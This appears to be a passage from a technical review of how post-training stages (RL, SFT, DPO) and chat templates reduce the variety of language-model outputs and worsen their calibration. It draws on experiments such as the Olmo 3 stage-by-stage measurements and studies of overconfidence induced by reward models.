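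In a small grid world, the same team gave two destinations equal rewards but made one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. If every path were equally likely, the model would reach the first destination 83 per cent of the time. They trained the model with GRPO, a common RL algorithm that compares each answer with others from the same group, and added a bonus for varied behaviour. The model found both destinations early in training but eventually chose the first almost every time. In a language model, the paths would correspond to different wordings or derivations of one answer, so an answer that can be reached in many ways starts with an advantage unrelated to its quality.

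A KL penalty opposes this drift. In the idealised setting, it would eventually bring the odds back to those of the reference model, but a run with a weak penalty may stop before that happens. The Olmo 3 runs had no KL penalty.

### When the model cannot represent the ideal

Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a pass-or-fail reward gives every fully correct model the same score. The expected reward is 1 whether a model repeats one correct answer or spreads its probability over thousands. Adding a KL penalty breaks this tie, and as the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the "filtered model", which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the odds between its correct answers unchanged.

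A real network may be unable to represent the filtered model, because it would have to adjust the probabilities at every point where correct answers diverge. Memorising one correct answer is much easier. When β is small, even a slight advantage in correctness outweighs any loss of variety, so training favours concentrated models that are almost always right over varied ones that make more mistakes.

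Dymetman illustrates this with strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which are correct if the first and last symbols match. The trained model chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, without access to the first. It can still be reliably correct by repeating the previous symbol, which produces 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.2 the trained model put 97 per cent of its probability on those three strings, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 per cent on 000 alone. The filtered model would have put about 49 per cent on the other six correct strings.

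The model's limits explain why it lost those six strings, but not why it went from three strings to one. It could have spread probability over all three copies, which is just as correct as always writing 000 and stays closer to the base model. That solution would have scored higher on the penalised objective, but training failed to find it. Dymetman reports that a version of the model that could represent the filtered model exactly also collapsed when β was small, though much less when training started from a solution for a moderate β. The path training takes therefore seems to matter both here and in the experiment with 1 and 2. Dymetman presents the wider argument as a qualitative prediction, not as a guarantee for large networks.

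Dymetman blames reverse KL for the collapse, which seems to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues. They disagree partly because they consider different objectives. GX-Chen and colleagues analyse a forward KL penalty added to a reward, whereas Dymetman recommends minimising the forward KL from the filtered model to the trained one, which amounts to SFT on correct answers sampled from the base model. A developer could therefore preserve more variety by using an automatic check to choose examples for imitation than by using the same check as a reward in RL. The remaining disagreement is over whether a language model is flexible enough to match its target closely.

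### Why a probability above zero is not enough

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty keeps a model from collapsing onto one or a few answers, because the KL-regularised optimum gives nonzero probability to every answer that has nonzero probability under the reference model.

The premise is sound, but a positive probability can still be far too small to matter. In the table above, answer b has a positive probability at β = 0.01 but appears only about once in 800 million samples. A language model trained without any penalty also normally gives every token some probability, so a positive probability does not show whether training used a penalty.

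The odds rule gives a more useful guarantee when all rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the optimum can then change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most exp(1/β). This limit is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. A strong penalty therefore protects variety at the optimum, but a weak one allows almost any amount of narrowing.

### How imitation narrows a model

The cross-entropy loss used in SFT does not similarly push a model to concentrate on one answer, because it rewards matching the frequencies in the examples. If the examples split 60 to 40 between two answers, a model that drifted to 90 and 10 per cent would incur a higher loss on every example of the less common answer.

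This protection depends on how varied the data is. Many fine-tuning sets contain only one answer to each prompt, and the loss on that prompt is lowest when the model always gives that answer. Raising the probability of the example's tokens also lowers the probability of the alternatives, including good ones that are missing from the data. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) attributes the loss of variety to two causes. Training on a small, curated set fits the dominant patterns and neglects rare ones, and it also erodes the range of responses that the model learned in pretraining. This erosion can make the model's outputs less varied than the base model's, even on prompts unlike any in the fine-tuning set.

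They used two collections of open-ended prompts to compare six models before and after SFT on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Answers to the same prompt became more alike in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception involved a Qwen model that had already been through other post-training. However, the Alpaca answers were written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been trained with RL, so some of the narrowness may come from that earlier training.

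To test their explanation, Klypa and Cherednichenko also tried two other losses, one that gives more weight to examples the model predicts poorly and one meant to reduce forgetting. Both produced more varied answers than ordinary cross-entropy in all twelve comparisons, which is consistent with their explanation. The results are only indirect evidence about forgetting, because they also prove that the second loss is equivalent to fitting a lower-temperature version of the model to the data. When sampled at normal temperature, the model therefore has a flatter output distribution than the fitted version, which would increase variety whether or not the model had retained more from pretraining.

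Theory therefore predicts that RL and SFT will differ on prompts with many acceptable answers. RL can push a model towards one answer even when all of them earn the same reward, and if one earns slightly more, RL can make the model almost certain to give it. SFT narrows a model only to the extent that its examples are narrow or the model forgets what it learned before. Low variety alone is weak evidence of RL, since SFT can also cause it. Answers much less varied than the model's training examples would be stronger evidence, but outsiders rarely have those examples, which may already be narrow if a model trained with RL wrote them.

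## Measured loss of variety, stage by stage

Inferring RL from repetitive answers assumes that RL reduces variety and that neither imitation nor anything else does. There are theoretical reasons to doubt the assumption about imitation. To measure these effects in practice, researchers have compared models' answers at successive stages of training and under different prompts.

### Ways to measure variety

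Per-input diversity is how much several answers to the same prompt differ. Across-input diversity is how much answers to different prompts differ, taking one answer per prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but a completely different answer to every other prompt, has a per-input diversity of 0 and an across-input diversity of 1. A model that ignores the prompt and picks at random between two unrelated answers scores about 0.5 on both, because its answers differ half the time. A preference for the number 97 lowers per-input diversity, and ending stories at a wedding party whatever the prompt lowers across-input diversity.

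Both scores need a way to decide how different two texts are. Lexical measures count words. The usual one is the number of distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, adjusted for the length of the text. If the answers contain T n-grams, of which U are distinct, and the vocabulary has V entries, then

EAD = U / ( V · [ 1 − (1 − 1/V)^T ] ).

Researchers average the score over n from 1 to 5. Its denominator is the average number of distinct items in T random draws from the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 1,600 tokens of text, the denominator is 1,587, so the score is almost the plain share of distinct n-grams. Real text repeats common words much more than random draws do, so answer length can still affect the result.

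Semantic measures take one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two answers and average it over all pairs. Logical measures use a classifier that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In the version Karouzos and colleagues use, a score near 0 means the answers imply one another, 1 means they are logically unrelated, and a score above 1 means contradictions outweigh implications.

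These measures can disagree even on very short answers. The table lists three invented pairs of replies to a question about visiting a museum, with the expected semantic and logical scores for each pair.

| Pair of answers | Distinct words | Embedding distance | Logical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The museum opens on Mondays." / "The museum never opens on Mondays." | 6 of 11 | Low | Above 1 |
| "The museum opens on Mondays." / "Monday visitors can get in." | 10 of 10 | Low | Near 0 |
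| "The museum opens on Mondays." / "Entry costs nine euros." | 9 of 9 | Higher | Near 1 |

The Vendi score expresses variety as an effective number of different answers. It equals exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities divided by the number of answers. Four identical answers score 1 and four unrelated answers score 4. Two unrelated answers that each appear twice score 2, but if one appears three times and the other once, the score falls to 1.75. Karouzos and colleagues calculate it from the same embeddings as their semantic measure, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

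### RLHF compared with SFT

The standard evidence that RL reduces variety comes from Kirk and colleagues. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further with PPO, the RL algorithm used in most early RLHF work. For each of 500 posts, they sampled sixteen summaries from each model at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. A measure of logical diversity showed no meaningful difference between the models.

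They repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older family of Meta models. The scores below are for the largest, which has 6.7 billion parameters. Best-of-N selection here chose from 64 summaries.

| Measure | SFT | RLHF | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-input, distinct n-grams | 0.79 | 0.07 | not reported |
| Per-input, embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | not reported |
| Across-input, distinct n-grams | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
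| Across-input, embedding distance | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Sixteen identical copies of a summary with no internal repetition would score about 0.06 on distinct n-grams. The RLHF model scored 0.07, so it was writing nearly the same summary every time. The per-input gap was large at every model size.

The across-input results are much weaker. Kirk and colleagues found slightly lower across-input diversity in the LLaMA model after RLHF and described this as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes answers to different prompts more alike. Embedding distance fell clearly in the smallest OPT model, from 0.73 to 0.63, but did not fall in the largest. RLHF made these models write similar summaries each time they were given the same post, but it did not make them write much the same summary of every post.

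The LLaMA summaries chosen by best-of-N selection were about as varied across posts as the SFT model's, or more so, in both wording and meaning. Kirk and colleagues concluded that using a reward model cannot by itself explain the RLHF model's lower across-input diversity. But they did not report best-of-N's per-input diversity, the measure on which RLHF had its large effect. Selection could well have narrowed the range of summaries for each post, since it favours the kind of summary the reward model scores highest.

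Another result conflicts with the theory that a stronger KL penalty preserves variety. When Kirk and colleagues tried penalties of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1, the higher ones gave less per-input diversity and generally worse summaries. The closed-form optimum cannot account for this, so something in the training process must have reduced variety as well. Their models may also have been less flexible than usual, because the team froze the first 80 per cent of the layers to save computing time.

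The study is evidence that RLHF can greatly reduce variety, at least in short summaries. It can't show how much variety SFT had already removed, because it did not include the base model. It also found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF models that followed general instructions. Kirk and colleagues suspected this was because the measures work best on short texts, and RLHF models tend to write longer answers. Another possible reason is that both models' outputs already had little variety, since the SFT model had imitated the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003.

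### Where the Olmo 3 models lose variety

The Olmo 3 family makes it possible to measure each stage separately, because the Allen Institute released the intermediate models. Karouzos and colleagues tested thirteen of them, all with 7 billion parameters:

- the base model;
- three stages of the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering;
- three stages of the Instruct line, which answers directly;
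- six RL-Zero models, which had RL without SFT or DPO.

The fifteen tasks included summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions on contested subjects. For most tasks, the team used 500 prompts and sampled sixteen answers to each at temperature 0.6. They removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring variety, so the scores cover only the final answers.

The following table gives the average change in semantic variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

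| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Base variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

In both lines with an SFT stage, SFT removed more variety than DPO and RL combined. The Think model kept 38 per cent of the base model's variety after SFT and 38 per cent at the end of training, so measuring average variety would not reveal which of these two checkpoints had been through RL. The RL-Zero models, which had RL but no SFT, each kept on average between about 87 and 99 per cent of the base model's variety, which suggests that low variety within this family is a sign of SFT.

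These averages combine tasks with very different results. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, SFT removed 20 per cent of the base model's variety from the Instruct line and DPO removed another 53. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO increased the Instruct model's variety by 21 points and RL then reduced it by 37, the largest loss from RL on any task. The reward for these problems was an exact check of the answer. In the Think line, RL changed variety on the same problems by less than a point. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to Think having little variety left to lose before RL, while Instruct still had some.

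They attribute the different effects of SFT mainly to the training data. Think-SFT learned from only two teachers, while the Instruct data came from a wider range of sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models. Both lines still ended with similar variety, about 1.8 effective answers out of sixteen on the Vendi score, compared with 3.4 for the base model. They therefore suggest that the data affects when and how sharply variety falls more than its final level.

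On story prompts, the finished Think model scored 0.80 on distinct n-grams, compared with 0.23 for the base model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model told more similar stories in more varied wording, so a study that counted only words would have reached a different conclusion. In the OPT summaries, by contrast, RLHF reduced variety in both wording and meaning, so the direction of the lexical change depends on the models and the task. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred Think's stories to the base model's in 97 per cent of comparisons.

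On PRISM, a set of prompts on values and controversial subjects, the base model had a logical score of 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers to the same question still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, even though embedding distance had fallen by 78 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether the contradictions reflected a real range of opinions or inconsistency.

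### Fewer errors or fewer kinds of correct answer

A model can become less varied simply because it stops making mistakes. If a base model gives the right answer half the time and a different wrong answer on each of the other attempts, training that removes the errors also removes most of the variety. Few people would call this loss of variety a defect, and any effective training method would cause it.

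To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers and measured embedding distance among all sixteen answers, then among the correct ones alone. On GSM8K, the distance among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. About 70 per cent of the loss of variety remains when errors are excluded.

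They estimate that narrowing among correct answers accounts for 83 per cent of the loss on IFEval, whose prompts set checkable constraints on the answer, and 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics. For Python programming problems, the estimates are 38 per cent on MBPP and less than 10 per cent on HumanEval, where nearly all of the lost variety came from programs that did not work. These shares are rough. Applying the GSM8K calculation to MBPP gives about 65 per cent for the finished Think model, well above 38. But the contrast between IFEval and HumanEval is large enough to hold despite such differences.

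Another weakness of the method is that it needs at least two correct answers to a problem, and a weak model gets two mostly on easy problems. The base model's correct answers and a trained model's therefore come from partly different sets of problems.

The same calculation makes the RL-Zero models look less varied than their averages suggest. One of them, trained for longer on programming rewards, wrote working programs in about two thirds of its attempts at HumanEval, compared with less than a fifth for the base model. Its answers as a whole were slightly more varied than the base model's (0.439 against 0.411), but among its working programs the embedding distance was only 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model and 0.091 for the finished Instruct model. An embedding designed for code also showed a drop from the base model, from 0.168 to 0.124, but a comparison of the programs' syntax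 found almost none. In this one model on one task, RL without SFT clearly improved performance, and the correct answers became more alike by both embedding measures.

RL seems to have changed the RL-Zero models very little in other respects. Their accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 50 to 61 per cent, while the base model scored 56 and the finished Think model 93. In creative writing, the judge had almost no preference between them and the base model. A model whose behaviour has barely changed will keep most of its variety. The 93 per cent figure for variety therefore shows that some RL runs leave variety nearly intact, but not that a run strong enough to produce a useful assistant would.

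### What the Olmo 3 comparison leaves open

Variety fell during SFT, so imitation does not always preserve it. Imitating human writing might not have the same effect, though. One of Think-SFT's two teachers was DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with RL, so RL could be the original cause of part of the 62 per cent loss.

The Instruct figures are even harder to interpret, because Instruct-SFT was trained from Think-SFT rather than from the base model. Its 38 per cent loss combines Think-SFT's earlier loss with a partial recovery during further SFT, which restored about 40 per cent of the lost variety on a typical task. SFT can therefore increase variety as well as reduce it, depending on the state of the model and the examples.

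The two lines are therefore also not a clean test of training data, because they differ in starting point, number of sources, types of task and whether the examples contain written-out reasoning. To isolate the effect of having only two teachers, researchers would have to train two copies of the same base model on data that differs only in who wrote the answers. Karouzos and colleagues recommend such experiments as future work.

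All thirteen models come from one family and are the same size, and the team measured each released model without repeating its training. The gain of 4 per cent and the loss of 5 per cent during RL are small enough that another run might reverse them. The large drop during SFT is much less likely to be due to chance, since it appeared on all fifteen tasks in the Think line. The test material for six tasks overlapped with the post-training data by 7 to 30 per cent, but the pattern was similar on the tasks with little or no overlap.

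### Prompts and sampling settings

Variety can also change without any training. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave models the same instructions both inside the full chat template and as bare text. They tested five post-trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on nine tasks, at temperature 1. Bare text produced more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons.

The difference was often large. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories from the ROCStory collection, its average embedding distance was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. In a separate test, the researchers asked for a random news item 1,024 times. The bare prompt produced headlines about sport, health, politics and other subjects, while the template produced mostly science headlines.

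This effect can occur without RL. One of the five models was the version of Tülu 3 released after SFT alone, and the template reduced its score on the same stories from 0.56 to 0.39. Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model using only SFT on the Tülu 3 data. Across six tasks scored by embedding distance, the template made that model's answers 12 to 25 per cent less varied.

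They then removed or replaced parts of the template to see which ones reduced variety. Replacing the usual markers with meaningless ones increased variety only slightly. Keeping plain labels for the user and the assistant, with no special markers, gave more variety than the full template but less than the bare instruction. The template also lowered the entropy of the model's next-token predictions over the first 50 steps. They attribute these effects to fine-tuning, where the model learns to associate the layout of a conversation with a certain kind of answer, so that the layout later triggers that kind of answer.

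Part of the effect may come from a mismatch between training and prompting. A model trained only on templated conversations is in an unfamiliar situation when it receives a bare prompt, and its answers may vary because they are less controlled. Yun and colleagues trained another copy of the 3B model without any template, so that a bare prompt matched its training. On longer stories from the WritingPrompts collection, this copy scored 0.53 for variety, compared with 0.55 for the template-trained model given a bare prompt and 0.42 for the same model given its template. On ROCStory, the corresponding scores were 0.40, 0.47 and 0.36. The mismatch therefore explains most of the extra variety on ROCStory but very little of it on WritingPrompts.

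Bare prompts also made some answers worse. Without the template, the 3B model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39 to 24 per cent, and the model followed fewer IFEval constraints.

One result in the five-model comparison supports the original inference. With the template in place, the SFT-only Tülu model was more varied than the other four on all six tasks scored by embedding distance. On ROCStory, even its answers with the template were slightly more varied than Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers without it. This would be expected if later training with preferences or rewards had made the other models less varied. But the models come from different developers and were trained on different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

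Karouzos and colleagues tested a different change of format, making the Think models answer without reasoning by supplying an empty reasoning section. They concluded that this did not restore variety on any task, but their own scores contradict this for summaries. On Reddit posts, the finished Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose substantially on both sets of news articles, while the average distance on the other twelve tasks stayed at about 0.118. The more varied summaries were worse. On the Reddit posts, the model's win rate against reference summaries fell from 38 to 13 per cent. Because this variety returned only with poor answers, it is probably not the variety that training removed, but an outsider who measured only embedding distance would not see the difference.

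Temperature had a smaller effect in these studies. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1. Moving from the recommended settings to theirs reduced the base model's semantic variety by 11 per cent, much less than the 62 per cent lost during SFT. The test also changed another sampling setting, so it does not measure temperature alone. Yun and colleagues found that higher temperatures made answers more varied, but much less so with a template.

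Asking for variety did not reliably restore it either. When Yun and colleagues told a templated model to be creative, its travel recommendations became more varied than those from the bare prompt. The variety of its ROCStory completions rose only from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 for the bare prompt, and its book recommendations became less varied.

Chat services usually add the template on their own servers, so most outsiders cannot remove it for a fair comparison with a base model. In the SFT-only experiment, the template's effect was 12 to 25 per cent, about as large as the loss from DPO in the Instruct line and several times the average loss from RL.

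## Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of a hundred answers given with 80 per cent confidence, about eighty should be correct. Calibration has a fixed standard, unlike variety, which an outsider can call low only by comparison with another model. Anyone with questions and their correct answers can therefore measure calibration without the base model. Poor calibration would be good evidence of RL if reward training usually damaged calibration and imitation usually preserved it.

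### Three kinds of confidence

Suppose a tester asks a model for the capital of Australia, lists four cities as options A to D, and reads off the probability the model gives to the letter for Canberra, say 0.7. If such probabilities match accuracy over many questions, the model has next-token calibration.

When a question has no listed options, the probability of answering Canberra is spread over many wordings, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", so the tester can sample 50 answers and group them by meaning. If 35 of them mean Canberra, the model's semantic confidence is 0.7. Semantic calibration compares this share with how often the most common answer is right.

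The tester can also simply ask how sure the model is. A reply such as "I am 90% sure" is verbalised confidence.

Next-token confidence requires token probabilities, while the other two need only text. The three can differ. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

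The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

The following example uses 100 invented answers in three bins.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
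| Above 0.8 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.115. The model is overconfident in the top two bins and slightly underconfident in the lowest.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not help anyone spot its errors. The model in the example is right 67 per cent of the time overall, so its ECE would be zero if it claimed 67 per cent confidence for every answer. The Brier score penalises such uninformative confidence. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is best only when the stated probabilities equal the true frequencies. ECE also depends on how researchers choose the bins, so its values are comparable only within a study.

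### Why imitation should preserve calibration

Cross-entropy, the loss used for base models and SFT, is also a proper scoring rule. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* to explain why base models are well calibrated although nobody trains them to be. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70 per cent on each of a group of questions, but that answer is right on only 60 per cent of them. Lowering the probability to 60 per cent would reduce the average loss by about 0.023 per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

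The rest of the argument is less secure. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. The adjustment also has to begin with the first token, before the model has written an answer, so it is easy to learn only if the network can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. Nakkiran and colleagues prove weaker versions of these two steps and treat the whole argument as a conjecture to test.

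Reward maximisation does not create the same pressure towards calibration. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the first right on 60 per cent of questions and the second on 40 per cent, and the model cannot tell the questions apart. If it gives the first answer with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward averages 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p). That is 0.52 for the calibrated model, with p = 0.6, and 0.60 for a model that always gives the first answer. The reward is therefore highest when the model is completely confident, even though it is right only 60 per cent of the time. A KL penalty would limit this effect but not reverse it.

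To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two datasets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and even those below a billion parameters did about as well as the largest. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

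Those models differed in many ways besides their loss. A more controlled comparison used three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and a version trained with SFT were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained with SFT and then DPO was much worse. Both trained versions started from the same base model, so the decline came from the DPO stage, either from its loss or from its data.

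This comparison separates kinds of loss rather than isolating RL, because DPO is itself supervised in method. The theory makes no prediction for models trained with DPO, RLHF or RLVR, so it does not rule out good calibration in any of them. At most, an outsider who found strong overconfidence could infer that some stage of training had used an objective other than plain cross-entropy.

Even that inference can fail when the training examples come from another model. A proper loss calibrates the student model to the teacher's text, which may be wrong. Suppose RL has taught the teacher always to give the answer that is right 60 per cent of the time. A student that imitates it perfectly will also give that answer every time, so it will have the lowest possible imitation loss and 100 per cent semantic confidence, but only 60 per cent accuracy.

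Semantic confidence is the share of samples that agree. A model whose answers become more alike without becoming more accurate will therefore show both semantic overconfidence and low variety.

### Conflicting results from successive stages

The idea that RLHF damages calibration predates this theory. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic found that base models with up to 52 billion parameters were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions. In what they called a quick experiment, they also tested versions of these models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The RLHF models appeared badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature adjustment, to 2.5, largely corrected this on three different evaluations.

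With two options, a temperature of 2.5 lowers a probability of 99 per cent to 86 per cent, and one of 90 per cent to 71 per cent. The success of this adjustment suggests that RLHF mostly exaggerated preferences the base model already had. If RLHF had raised each of the base model's option probabilities to the power 2.5 and rescaled them to sum to one, the adjustment would undo it exactly. In the closed-form optimum, RLHF would have this effect if the reward rose by 1.5β for each unit increase in the base model's log-probability.

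A base model sampled at temperature 0.4 would then give one-letter answers with the same frequencies as the RLHF model at temperature 1, so someone who saw only the answers could not tell the two apart without knowing the temperature. Kadavath and colleagues mention that in earlier tests for gender bias, RLHF models also scored much like a plain language model at a lower temperature. They warn, however, that more intensive RL might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature cannot fix. Post-training did more than sharpen the distribution in text-davinci-002, whose ranking of random numbers bore little relation to that of the base models.

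The best-known before-and-after comparison is a plot in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which showed worse calibration on multiple-choice questions after post-training. Because the plot compares only the models before and after post-training, it cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of the earlier instruction tuning. Developers have since mostly stopped publishing such results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent releases or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them.

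*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the training stages separately and attributed the loss of calibration to imitation. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on either Alpaca's synthetic examples or an equal amount of conversations written by volunteers for the OpenAssistant project. They measured next-token calibration on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia articles and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, and Alpaca worsened it most. They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca model for three epochs, or passes through the data, and found no significant further decline.

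Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca harmed calibration more than OpenAssistant did because its examples are so alike. A language model generated them from only 175 human-written tasks, whereas thousands of volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant. Training on OpenAssistant improved calibration on MMLU during the first epoch, but calibration then deteriorated quickly.

This pattern is compatible with the theory of proper losses because the theory concerns the loss on new text. Repeated training on a small dataset can keep lowering the loss on the training examples while raising it on other text. Nakkiran and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers, which are often overconfident because developers keep training them after the loss on new images has begun to rise. Developers of base models usually stop training before the loss on new text starts to rise.

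The finding that RLHF did no harm is weaker than it looks, because fine-tuning had already damaged the model's calibration. The team also ran RLHF with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA had limited the damage during fine-tuning too, so RL that trained all the weights might have had a larger effect. For an outsider, the SFT result matters more, because it means a model can become overconfident without going through RL. Although Alpaca's examples came from an RL-trained model, OpenAssistant's came from people.

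### Why reward models favour confident answers

The reward model used in RLHF may be a source of verbalised overconfidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers, one marked as better, from a public test set for reward models. They added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When they compared two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with high confidence, even if the answer was the worse of its pair. When they gave the better answer low confidence and the worse one high confidence, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the scores.

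Leng and colleagues note that preference data rarely include prompts that ask for a confidence score, or answers that contain one. Ordinary training therefore gives the reward model few examples that would teach it to penalise high confidence in a wrong answer. The reward model might, for example, score an answer 0.2 points higher with "confidence 10" than with "confidence 3". If it does so whether or not the answer is correct, then by the odds rule at β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the confident version by about 55 in both cases.

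The released models they tested fit this account. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the stated confidence of a Llama 3 8B model trained with SFT varied widely, while that of its successor trained with PPO was almost always high. A Tülu 2 model showed the same change after DPO.

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than SFT, but their results for Llama 3 8B show a lower expected calibration error (ECE) after PPO in nine of twelve comparisons. On GSM8K with written-out reasoning, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55 to 74 per cent. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which here gives about 98 per cent before PPO and almost 100 per cent after. Calibration therefore improved because the model made fewer mistakes, while its stated confidence stayed near the maximum.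 The SFT model was already almost as confident, so high stated confidence on this task would have been poor evidence of RL.

A variation on the experiment gives more direct evidence about the reward model. Some PPO prompts included a request for a confidence score, so the ordinary reward model could score the model's stated confidence. ECE was higher than after standard PPO in nine of the twelve Llama comparisons. For direct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, ECE was 0.46 after SFT, 0.43 after standard PPO and 0.55 after PPO with the confidence prompts.

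A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open post-trained models the same answers to MMLU questions, either in the user's message or as the model's own earlier reply. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for answers presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers elicited confidence. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

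If the models were only deferring to users, they would have shown the opposite result. The researchers suggest that the models treat having given an answer as a sign that it was probably right. Outsiders could run this comparison with text alone, but it would not yet tell them much about rewards, because the study tested only finished models and not versions from before RL. The effect could equally come from imitating assistants that stand by their answers.

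### Miscalibration in base models

On some measures, base models are not well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared their six models with the corresponding base models on MMLU, counting the confidence given to all four options. The table shows ECE averaged over the six.

| Measure of confidence | Base model | Post-trained, no chat template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
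| Probability of the option's letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an option is correct | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated level, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Post-training made calibration worse on every measure, and the chat template accounted for only a small part of the change. But the base models were already poor at stating their confidence in words. Their average ECE for stated percentages was 0.39, higher than the post-trained models' 0.22 for letter probabilities. A tester who has access only to text therefore can't take badly calibrated percentages as proof of post-training. Token probabilities separate base models from post-trained ones much better, although individual models varied widely. With the template, the ECE for letter probabilities ranged from 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.42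 for Gemma 3 4B.

The wording of a question can affect the calibration of even token probabilities. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in MMLU questions with "none of the above", their largest base model chose that option too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration fell.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that were well calibrated when answering mathematics problems directly became underconfident when they used chain-of-thought, writing out their reasoning before answering. If a model reaches the right answer in 30 of 50 attempts and various wrong answers in the other 20, its semantic confidence is only 60 per cent. But if its most common answer is right on nearly every such problem, its accuracy is close to 100 per cent.

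The theory predicts this failure, because a model that needs several steps to solve a problem cannot predict its final answer before it starts. To test this explanation, the researchers trained small LoRA add-ons for five sizes of Qwen base model to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. The base model was well calibrated where the add-ons predicted this distribution accurately. The add-ons predicted it poorly mainly in the chain-of-thought cases, which also had high calibration error.

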